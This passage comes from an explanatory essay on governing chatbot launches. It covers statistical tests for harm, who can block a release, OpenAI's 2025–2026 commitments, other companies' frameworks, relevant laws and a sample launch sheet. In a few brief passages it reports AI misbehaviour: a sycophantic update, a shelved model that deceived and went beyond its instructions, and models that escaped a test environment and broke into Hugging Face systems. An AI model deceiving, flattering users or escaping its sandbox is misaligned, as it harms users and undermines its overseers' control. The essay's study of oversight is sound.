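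Tribbia tested this on invented data for 100,000 users, with a known effect built in. The method recovered 81% to 88% of the effect on the number of days people were active, compared with 63% for a simpler model that ignored the version. It fell short because a few weeks of past use imperfectly measure someone's habits. Correcting for this brought the main estimate to 102% of the true effect but made the estimates for two other outcomes worse, so analysts can't apply the correction automatically.

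Real data would be harder to analyze, because programmers and novelists may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. If programmers become busier in the month of an update, the method could wrongly attribute their extra usage to the improvement in coding. It adjusts for past activity and type of subscription, but it can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

The method also can't detect an effect that is the same for everyone, because subtracting the average removes it along with the effects of advertising and the news. If an update made a chatbot equally flattering on every subject and everyone used it 10% more as a result, the estimate wouldn't include that increase. Tribbia's outcomes also all measure engagement, so a positive result might mean that people found the model useful or that they had become dependent on it.

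An analyst could replace quality with a sycophancy score for each conversation topic, and activity with later signs of distress. This would compare people who discuss relationships with people who write code, and those groups probably differ in distress whatever the chatbot does. Delaying the update by two weeks for a random 5% of users would give much better evidence about short-term effects.

### Choosing the harms and the limits

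No statistical rule can detect a harm that nobody measures, such as the sycophancy of OpenAI's April 2025 update or the effects on people who never use the product. Statistics can still show how many people a given margin for added harm would affect. With 800 million weekly users, a margin of 0.01 percentage points allows harm to reach 80,000 more people a week. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is, whether those people agreed to the risk, and how much the update helps everyone else. A margin that is reasonable for mildly annoying answers could be indefensible for advice that might lead to a death.

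Choosing the error rates requires a similar judgement. The sequential test above has a 1% chance of stopping a harmless update and a 10% chance of missing a harmful one, so it is better at avoiding unnecessary delays than at catching harmful updates. If the rates were swapped, the launch would stop after three harmful cases instead of five in the first 500 conversations. The test would then delay one harmless update in ten, which may be acceptable if the harm is severe and the old version works well.

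## Who can stop a launch and on what evidence

Whether a new version of an AI product launches can depend more on who has the burden of proof than on what the tests found. Suppose an A/B test shows that people use a new version of a chatbot more and rate it higher, but two of six expert reviewers think something is wrong with it. If the reviewers must prove harm to stop the launch, they will nearly always fail, because proving a rare or slow harm can take hundreds of thousands of users or many months. If the product team must show that the version is safe enough, the same lack of evidence holds the launch back. In April 2025 OpenAI in effect put the burden on its testers and released an update that flattered users, then withdrew it within days.

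### OpenAI's promises of May 2025

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, listing hallucination (stating invented facts), deception, reliability and personality. It committed to stopping a launch based on indirect measures or reviewers' impressions, even if the A/B results were favourable. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to publish each update's known limitations. It would "in some cases" run an "alpha" trial, in which volunteers try an update and comment on it before launch.

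An alpha trial might well have stopped the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it right away, and people like them are the most likely to volunteer. Such a trial is less useful for finding harm to vulnerable people, since few people in a crisis will sign up to test software.

OpenAI promised to weigh numbers and qualitative signals together, but it didn't say who decides whether to launch, how many testers have to object, what evidence they need or who can overrule them. A manager could consider an objection, launch anyway and still have followed the process.

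For the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, the chain of command is clearer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee can also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

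Individual reviewers therefore have no veto. They have to persuade the leaders or get their objection to a committee that can impose a delay. An objection that stays in a Slack channel, as the testers' discussion of sycophancy may have, does not reach anyone who can delay the launch.

### "Code Orange"

In October 2025, five months after OpenAI made these promises, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

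The daily-user target made it harder to object to a launch. If a new version raised daily users by 1%, that would be a fifth of the year-end goal, and anyone who wanted to hold the version back would have to argue against that gain. The target didn't break any promise, since a company can want more users and still block bad launches. Only one of the memo's goals is public, so the others may have concerned safety. xAI's staff had a similar incentive not to object when Elon Musk championed time spent with Grok.

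The target also makes it more important whom OpenAI chooses to decide on launches. Even an honest executive who has to find another 5% of users by December is a poor judge of whether two uneasy testers are right. OpenAI had just formed a council of outside experts on mental health and human-computer interaction, but the council only advises and can't stop a launch.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

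The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch came in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. It cancelled the release after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

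In May 2025 OpenAI said it used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches. By September 2026 it was describing "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for GPT-6 Astra, the previous model. (Alignment means that a model does what its developers and users intend.) OpenAI seems to have kept at least this part of its promise, at some commercial cost.

The case doesn't test the harder part, which was blocking a launch that users like. The concerns came from internal tests, and there is no public sign that reviewers had to overrule a favourable A/B result. An agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is an obvious danger to the company that sells it, whereas a flattering chatbot may increase sales. Two months earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so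 tolerance for unauthorised behaviour was already low.

Outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or how far below it the model fell. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, only about a month after it had planned to release the one it shelved.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing releases. A model now goes through three stages: research, use by staff and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, and it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. Some tests replay records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave.

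After release, OpenAI's AI agents and staff look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or illicit copying of the model, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. Flattery and emotional dependence aren't on that list, although OpenAI has separate work on mental health.

OpenAI has also moved the burden of proof for some training decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The people who want to proceed have to make that argument, and gaps in the evidence count against them. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and the guidelines cover training, not updates to a chatbot's personality.

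OpenAI's pauses in training show how a hold can work. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped some training for two weeks, then resumed smaller runs under stricter controls. It restarted a large run on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. During a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, staff investigated another breach and added two independent barriers. A product team could likewise stop work on a disputed update and make changes before resuming it.

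### What other companies publish

Most large AI companies have a safety framework, a public document that describes how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still release a chatbot that flatters people.

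The table compares what five companies have published about how they decide whether to launch. The entries for Anthropic, Meta and xAI come from *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and *AI Safety Index* (2025), two reports by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. The descriptions of Meta and xAI date from December 2025, and either company may have changed its framework since.

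| Company | What it has published | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Which bodies recommend, decide and oversee | Executives can reject the advisers' recommendations |
| Anthropic | A comparatively detailed framework, with commitments to outside audits | Thresholds in words instead of numbers, and weaker commitments to pause than before |
| Google | A method for health products in which clinicians and developers set pass marks together | It covers only health |
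| Meta | Thresholds based on outcomes | A high trigger for action, and no clear decision maker |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds | Few risks covered, and no stated link between a breach and any action |

xAI's weakness is instructive, because the institute described it in the same month that Grok's image editing began to get out of hand. A number doesn't protect anybody unless someone has to act when the product exceeds it. Those thresholds didn't necessarily cover sexualised images, but X took more than a week to impose its first limit on them.

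Anthropic disputes that it needs to pause as OpenAI did. It told Axios that its guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That may be true of models breaking out of test environments, but such guardrails don't help against an ordinary decline in quality. Anthropic's postmortems show that it has reversed product changes after 4 to 34 days.

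Google's method is the closest to what a chat assistant needs. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, recommends that clinical and development teams set numerical pass marks for each stage of a product, based on how dangerous the use is. For example, an assistant that summarises a patient's notes might need a strict limit on missed allergies, while one that explains a diagnosis might need a strict limit on confusing answers.

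They score accuracy, safety and usefulness separately, because an answer can do well on one and badly on another. For example, accurate details about methods of self-harm are still dangerous. Before a full release, they suggest pilots, staged rollouts or "silent" trials, in which the system works on real cases without anyone relying on its answers. After release, they recommend active monitoring because they think complaints and reports of serious incidents probably won't be enough. The paper is a proposal with examples, so it doesn't show how often a clinician at Google has stopped a launch.

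In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors' objections are harder to dismiss because outsiders have no user target to meet, but under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to launch.

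### What the law requires

Several laws now require companies to monitor AI products or report incidents. The table lists the duties most relevant to a chatbot, with their main numbers.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties after release | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring | Collect and analyse data throughout the system's life, and report serious incidents | Usually 15 days to report, 10 for a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
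| Code of practice under the EU AI Act | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Monitor severe risks and report serious incidents | 2 to 15 days to report, depending on the harm |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Follow a published safety framework and report critical incidents | 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
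| California's 2025 law on companion chatbots | Operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs | Follow a protocol for suicidal users and report crisis referrals each year from July 2027 | A reminder to take a break every 3 hours for known minors |
| New York's law on AI companions | Operators of AI companions | Follow a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts | A reminder every 3 hours that the companion isn't human |

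The numbers in these laws are deadlines and intervals. A company that reports a death on time has met its reporting duty, but none of the laws specifies how many users a chatbot may harm or how many such deaths should end a rollout.

Frik and colleagues note that the EU's monitoring duty for high-risk systems requires companies to gather data actively rather than just wait for complaints. But a general chat assistant usually isn't a high-risk system, and the EU has postponed its main high-risk rules until at least December 2027. The code of practice does apply to the models behind the big chatbots. Under the code, companies might have to report a suicide linked to one of them, but they wouldn't have to report a rise in flattery by itself.

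OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its practices for models under the EU AI Act, and OpenAI (2026) says the framework also covers the California act. The company also maintains a separate Preparedness Framework, which has its own definitions of catastrophic risk. Both frameworks are about disasters, so neither covers everyday behaviour.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks throughout a system's life. Its 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI mainly describes the difficulties. Neither sets limits, so companies have to choose their own.

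The law could reasonably leave out numerical limits on harm. A single limit would be too strict for a recipe assistant or too loose for one that discusses suicide, and companies would define "harm" in whatever way kept them below it. Regulators could require each company to write down its own limits before a launch and keep the results, so that an investigator could later check whether the company had followed them.

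### Should reviewers have a veto?

Reviewers' judgements are subjective. One reviewer may call an answer warm while another calls it flattering. When two people reviewed the AI interviewer Zara, one was much stricter than the other. If any single reviewer could block a launch, the decision might depend on who was reviewing that week.

Written criteria and blind comparison can turn a reviewer's sense that a new version "feels slightly off" into evidence that a manager can't easily dismiss. They can also show that the reviewer was wrong. Suppose several reviewers read 200 pairs of answers to the same prompts, one from the new version and one from an older version, without knowing which is which. For each pair, they pick the more flattering answer, using written examples of what counts. If the versions are equally flattering, they will pick the new one about 100 times. A company that wants to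 rule out a rate of 60% could approve the new version only if reviewers pick it at most 108 times. An equally flattering version would then pass about 88% of the time, and one that was more flattering in 60% of pairs would pass only about 5% of the time. At three minutes a pair, the comparison takes ten hours of work.

Delay is a more serious objection. Good updates help people, and a company that holds back every disputed one will deprive users of many improvements. Let $p$ be the chance that a disputed version has a serious fault, $H$ the harm a faulty version does each day, and $B$ the good a sound version does each day. If a faulty version would stay live for $t$ days before the company withdrew it, and a hold of $T$ days would reveal the fault, then the hold is worthwhile when

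$$pHt > (1-p)BT, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H}{B} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{T}{t}.$$

In the invented example used earlier for GPT-4o, a version that had passed its A/B test had a 10% chance of a serious fault, which rose to about 31% if testers objected. Suppose a faulty version would stay live for a week. Without an objection, a 14-day hold is worthwhile only if the daily harm from a faulty version is more than 18 times the daily benefit of a sound one. An objection lowers that threshold to 4.5 times, and also shortening the hold to three days lowers it to about 1. A short hold after an objection is therefore easy to justify, even for a fairly mild fault.

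Three days is enough to check for flattery but not for dependence that develops over months, which takes a holdout group to detect.

People may also be afraid to use an absolute veto. A junior reviewer who could cancel the year's biggest release would face enormous pressure not to. Imposing a three-day hold is a much smaller step, so the power to do so may stop more bad launches than a veto would, and it does less harm when the reviewer is mistaken.

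Whether a launch goes ahead when the hold ends should depend on the suspected harm. If reviewers worry that a chatbot uses too many emojis, it can launch unless they have found something worse. If they worry that it encourages delusions, the launch should stay blocked until the product team has shown that any increase in this behavior is below an agreed margin.

Whoever overrules an objection should record the reasons and sign them. The records also help the company learn how good its reviewers are. It learns most from overruled objections, because it can see what happened after those launches but not what a blocked version would have done. If five of twenty launches that went ahead despite an objection led to a serious problem, compared with one in fifty launches without an objection, the reviewers are well worth listening to, even though they were wrong three times out of four. OpenAI already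 has a model for handling such disagreements. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose that OpenAI publish a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree.

### A sample launch sheet

This example sheet is for a general chat assistant with 10 million weekly users. The limits are invented, and a real company would set its own. The margins are for the non-inferiority test described earlier.

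| Measure | Limit | Owner | Action on breach | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, in blind comparisons with a fixed older version | Reviewers pick the new version in at most 108 of 200 pairs | Head of model behaviour | Don't start the live test | A retrained version passes with 200 new pairs |
| Seriously harmful answers, in randomly chosen live conversations | The sequential test for 0.1% against 0.3%, which stops the launch at, for example, 5 cases in the first 500 | Head of safety review | Return everyone to the old version the same day | Staff have found the cause, and a corrected version passes a new test |
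| Users flagged for possible psychosis or mania | Margin of 0.02 percentage points, with about 500,000 users in each group | Clinical lead | Stop adding users, and return everyone to the old version if clinicians confirm the increase | Clinicians approve the correction, and the corrected version passes |
| Tasks solved, checked by result | Margin of 2 percentage points, with about 5,000 tasks in each group | Head of product | Stop adding users | A corrected version passes on new tasks |
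| Users who still think the advice was good after four weeks | Margin of 5 percentage points, with about 800 answers from each group | Head of user research | Withdraw the update within seven days | A retrained version passes a new four-week survey |

The following rules apply to the whole sheet:

1. The final decision belongs to a named executive who has no usage target.
2. Any two expert reviewers can impose one three-day hold on a launch, and they must state in writing what they think is wrong.
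3. The executive can overrule an objection or a limit only in writing, before the launch continues.
4. A version that fails a test can't take the same test again unless the team has changed it.
5. A random 5% of users stay on the old version until the four-week survey is complete, except for urgent safety fixes.
6. The team may use daily users, messages and ratings to choose between versions that pass all the tests available before launch, but a gain in any of them can't make up for a breach.

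After a full release, the third limit would allow up to 2,000 more flagged users per week. Most might be false alarms, but the executive should see that number next to the percentage before signing.
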